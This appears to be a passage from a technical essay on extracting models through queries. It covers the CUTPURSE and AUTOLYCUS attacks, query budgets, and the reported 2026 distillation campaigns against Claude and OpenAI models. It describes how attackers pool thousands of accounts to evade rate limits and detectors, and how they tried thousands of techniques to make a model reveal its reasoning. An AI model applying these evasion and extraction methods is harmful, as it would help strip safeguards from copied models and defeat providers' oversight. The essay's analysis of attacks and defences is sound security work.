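Magara and colleagues, whose CUTPURSE attack bisects between inputs with different labels, tested which parts of the explanation help. They used six datasets and five types of model, with at most 1,000 queries for most datasets. Choosing features by SHAP ranking was no better on average than choosing them at random (a difference of −0.16 percentage points). LIME's intervals helped more, raising fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points for a logistic regression that recommends crops.

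However, these intervals describe the data rather than the target model. By default, LIME cuts each feature at the quartiles of its background data, the values that split the data into four equal parts. An attacker can estimate these quartiles from a few real inputs. In the twelve cases where LIME's intervals clearly helped, intervals estimated by the attacker worked about as well. For the crop model, one input per class was enough.

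| Attack | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Random features, no intervals | 68.8% |
| AUTOLYCUS with LIME's intervals withheld | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS | 76.3% |
| Random features, attacker's own intervals | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | 80.1% |

CUTPURSE did best on average without requesting explanations, although it did worse than AUTOLYCUS on the two datasets whose features are all categorical. All five attacks started with examples of every class.

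In a separate test, Magara and colleagues withheld the starting examples for some classes. They used AUTOLYCUS's query-generation method on eight models that classified either 17 crops or ten handwritten digits. Fidelity fell by an average of 9.3 points when they left out six crops or three digits, and by 20.2 points when they left out 11 crops or six digits.

Both losses are smaller than expected if the surrogates had missed the withheld classes entirely. With all the starting examples, fidelity on these models was about 71%. The withheld classes made up about a third of the inputs in the milder case, so missing them all should have lowered fidelity by about 24 points. The attack probably reached many of these classes by changing examples of other classes. This is plausible when each class is 6% or 10% of the data, but it is weak evidence that the attack could reach a class with a hit rate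 of 0.0001. Bisection can't find such a class either, because CUTPURSE chooses its pairs from the starting examples.

### What counts as one query

Papers on these attacks don't all count queries the same way. Aïvodji and colleagues send every input to both a prediction service and an explanation service, so their 1,000 queries are 2,000 requests. Magara and colleagues count a prediction and its explanation as one query, as in AUTOLYCUS. If each explanation counted as a separate query, AUTOLYCUS could submit only half as many inputs within the same query budget, and CUTPURSE's advantage would probably grow.

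The service may also evaluate the model many times to answer one query, which makes query counts even harder to compare. If LIME tests 5,000 variations of each input, an attacker who requests 1,000 explanations causes 5 million evaluations of the target model. The extra evaluations may not matter to an attacker limited by price or rate limits, because the company runs them. But a comparison that counts 1,000 queries for both this attack and a label-only attack would be misleading, because the label-only attack causes only 1,000 evaluations.

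The number of hidden evaluations also limits what some explanations can reveal. Suppose an explanation method uses only the target's labels for the variations it tests. If every label is "allow", the explanation reveals no more about the flagged region than those labels do. The qp bound therefore still applies, with q counting all the evaluations. For the secret 40-bit combination, 5 million evaluations have at most a one in 200,000 chance of finding the flagged input.

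An exact counterfactual search can avoid this limit by using the model's structure instead of testing inputs. If the owner stores the 40-bit combination as a decision tree, the search can follow the branches to the "flag" leaf, and a single counterfactual gives the attacker the whole combination.

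## What deployed services show about query budgets

A limit of 10,000 queries per customer stops a blind attacker who needs a million, unless the attacker can open a hundred accounts. Few companies publish enough about their customers' usage to show how often attackers do this. Most of the public evidence comes from companies that sell access to language models. In 2026, some of them accused Chinese competitors of sending their models millions of prompts and training on the answers. This is usually called distillation, which developers also use legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

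### What sets the limit

Price alone rarely stops an attack on a simple classifier. At Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per prediction, 24 million queries would cost $2,400. The 2016 attacks on logistic regression models that returned scores took 41 queries on average, so few that price hardly matters. An attacker also has no reason to pay more for an answer than labeling the same input by hand would cost.

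Answers from a large language model cost more, but providers sell subscriptions for a flat fee. An extra query costs nothing until the subscriber reaches a usage limit, so the attacker's cost depends on the number of subscriptions. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the China-based companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

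Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, describe an attacker with K accounts, each of which sends at most T queries in the time available. The budget is then

q = K × T.

An attacker with one account has to make T large, which makes the account easy to spot and restrict. With hundreds of accounts, the attacker can send about as many queries from each as an ordinary customer does.

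Detection cuts the query budget by ending the attack early. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that the agencies behind the warning want providers to look for, such as round-the-clock activity and new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits. The agencies also suggest sending suspected attackers to a weaker model without telling them. That could be worse than a ban for someone searching for a rare class, because a long run of "allow" answers no longer puts an upper limit on the hit rate if some of them came from a different model.

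Time matters too, because providers keep replacing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one competitor, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A search for a rare class can be too slow to keep up with such changes. At 1,000 queries a day, a million queries take nearly three years, and a payment company that retrains its fraud model every month would have changed it more than thirty times by then. The new versions may well flag many of the same payments, though, so a seed example can remain useful after the model it came from is replaced.

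### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges over the whole period, which a busy customer could easily reach, although some accounts may have sent far more than others.

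Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger figures. The last column of the table shows each total divided by the number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
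| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its peak, the traffic that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. Moonshot's traffic was spread much more thinly, with almost 300,000 requests from 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, or fewer than six per account per day. A per-account limit could have slowed the first campaign but would hardly have affected the second.

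Bans didn't end the Alibaba campaign immediately either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates Anthropic's public accusation against Alibaba to late June, and Anthropic's count for the company runs to July.

These totals are only a rough guide to the number of queries used for copying. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges during ten days in June to clean up answers it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its own software. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their customers' requests to Claude and showed them its answers, so some of that traffic was not only for copying. But the totals leave out transcripts that companies bought from resellers. Buyers get the target model's answers without sending any queries,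 so limits on their accounts have no effect.

The joint advisory of 8 September is less precise, but it covers copying from several American developers' models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. In it, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The advisory contains at least one inconsistency, because it includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

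On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of how it works through a task. According to the news agency ANI's report *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, or about four per user. OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped all of this activity by 28 July, about four weeks after the activity began.

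OpenAI linked a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot but didn't know whether everyone involved belonged to one operation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. The figures count attempts, which OpenAI called "not necessarily successful" without giving a success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

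The accused companies have said little in public. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported in February that none of the three had responded. In September, the Associated Press reported in *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer its request for comment. China's foreign ministry told the US to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears". Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware, but the agencies later said that it trained K3 on a significant amount of Claude data.

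Nearly all the numbers therefore come from the accusers, who have commercial and political interests. In its February post, for example, Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. It says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. Several providers and agencies report that one organisation can pool thousands of accounts, so that claim seems fairly safe, but the individual totals deserve more caution.

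### What pooling accounts changes

A hypothetical attacker with 24,000 accounts, each limited to 1,000 queries a day, could send 24 million queries a day. The number of accounts matches Anthropic's February figure, and the daily limit is close to the 860 exchanges per account at Alibaba's alleged peak.

If an attacker sends a classifier 24 million independent, blind queries a day and the hit rate is 10⁻⁶, the attacker expects 24 hits a day. With a hit rate of 10⁻¹², the expected number is 0.000024, so the chance of at least one hit in a day is about 1 in 42,000.

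| Hit rate | Average wait with one account | Average wait with 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10 days | 36 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 years | 1 hour |
| 10⁻⁸ | 270 years | 4 days |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 27,000 years | 14 months |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.7 million years | 114 years |

A per-account limit therefore gives little protection to a moderately rare class. To keep this attacker's daily chance of a hit below 5% at a hit rate of 10⁻⁶, the service would have to limit each account to two queries a day, which few paying customers would accept.

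Extreme rarity protects a class against blind queries, even when the pooled budget is very large. Adding 15 features cancels a 24,000-fold increase in the budget if an input must have each of them in one particular half of its range. If the required part is nine tenths of the range, 96 more features are enough. Had the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba been blind queries, they would have had only a 0.015% chance of hitting a class with a hit rate of 10⁻¹².

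The protection disappears if the attacker has a good idea of where to look. But by the qp bound, 151 million label-only queries have at most a 0.014% chance of finding the secret 40-bit combination, however the attacker chooses them.

The example also assumes that the attacker can get 24,000 accounts. That is plausible for a service open to anyone with an email address and a payment card, but much less plausible for a fraud model whose owner sells predictions to a few hundred merchants and vets each merchant before signing a contract.

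Blind queries might also be easier to detect than the queries in the 2026 campaigns. Diao and colleagues describe detectors that compare each account's queries with normal behaviour, and note that a pool of accounts can evade them because each account looks benign. But pooling only hides the volume of queries, and a payment with uniformly random values in 50 fields looks strange even if it is the only query its account sends.

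Diao and colleagues propose a defence that makes extra accounts less useful. A language model uses random numbers to choose among possible answers. Their method links those numbers across accounts, so different accounts asking similar questions get related answers, while the answers within one account remain independent. In the simplest version, every account gets the same first answer, the same second answer, and so on.

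The 24,000 hypothetical accounts would then receive only 1,000 different answers a day. Suppose the model gives an unusual answer to a prompt once in a million times. The accounts would almost certainly receive it within a day if their answers were independent, but the chance is only 0.1% if the answers are linked, because either every account gets it or none does. The expected number of hits is still 24 a day, since 0.1% of 24,000 is 24, but the attacker gets none on 999 days out of 1,000.

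This defence can't protect an ordinary classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input and so has no random numbers to link. It is also less effective against an attacker who sends very different queries from each account, as in a blind search.

### Prompts aimed at known tasks

The senders in the 2026 campaigns already knew that Claude was good at reasoning, coding and using software tools, and what a useful request looked like, so they did not have to search blindly. Anthropic says the prompts in its February cases concentrated on these tasks. It gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, variations of which arrived tens of thousands of times. Nearly every well-formed coding question gets a usable answer, so the hit rate was probably close to 1, compared with 0.0001 in the four-field transaction model.

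Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi queried Claude with conversations that real users had held with the companies' own models. Such conversations are an even better source of queries because they come from something close to the natural distribution, so the hit rate for any class is close to its natural prevalence. If one user conversation in 100,000 contained some unusual kind of request, Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges would include about four examples.

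Diao and colleagues distinguish copying one valuable skill from copying a model's general ability to follow instructions. Copying the general ability typically takes far more queries because the queries have to cover many subjects. Diao and colleagues regard the copying of a single skill as the more relevant threat and cite Anthropic's February report in support. An attacker who wants only coding skill can use every query on coding and doesn't need to know how the target behaves on other subjects.

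Anthropic reports one episode that looks more like a search. An unnamed company sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company then used the techniques that worked on a larger scale. Like a seed example, the first successes made later queries much more productive. With a hit rate of 1 in 4,000, 12,000 independent random draws would have a 95% chance of at least one hit. But people who knew how language models behave presumably designed these attempts, so the episode is weak evidence about blind search.

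### Rare behaviour in a copied language model

A surrogate trained on many exchanges may still not have learned the target's rare behaviour. Suppose Claude responded oddly to one in ten million ordinary requests. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges had been ordinary requests, they would have included 1.3 odd responses on average, with a 27% chance of none. But the exchanges were mostly about coding and tools, so odd behaviour on medical questions, for example, might never have appeared.

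Refusals are probably the closest real example of a rare class, because coding prompts rarely trigger them. In its September report, Anthropic says that the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude do not transfer to a copy. We would expect this if the copy's training data contained few refusals, but it doesn't show that the attackers failed to find them, since a company that wants a capable model may discard the refusals it collects.

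Anthropic also says that, in its own research, a copied model could help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects. So a surrogate may acquire some abilities in areas that its queries barely touched, perhaps because the same general reasoning applies there. Anthropic gives no figures for either claim, and neither establishes the copy's fidelity on rare inputs. Measuring that would require comparing the original and the copy on a set of such inputs.

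It would also require defining the rare class, which is harder for a text generator than for a classifier with a fixed list of labels. Grading is the reported use closest to classification. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude score answers against written criteria and used the scores to train its own model. The rare class might then be the top score, or a score that Claude gives only to one unusual kind of mistake. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude gave each score.

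None of these campaigns was an attempt to extract a rare class from a deployed classifier. We also can't infer from them how common such attacks are, because the reports concern language models, and a payment company that discovered someone copying its fraud model would have little reason to announce it.

The company might never discover the attack. If each account is limited to 1,000 queries a day, 30 accounts could send 30,000 blind queries in one day, which would probably be enough to find a flagged payment in the four-field model. An attacker who already had a flagged payment could search for 100 boundary points in a day with two accounts.
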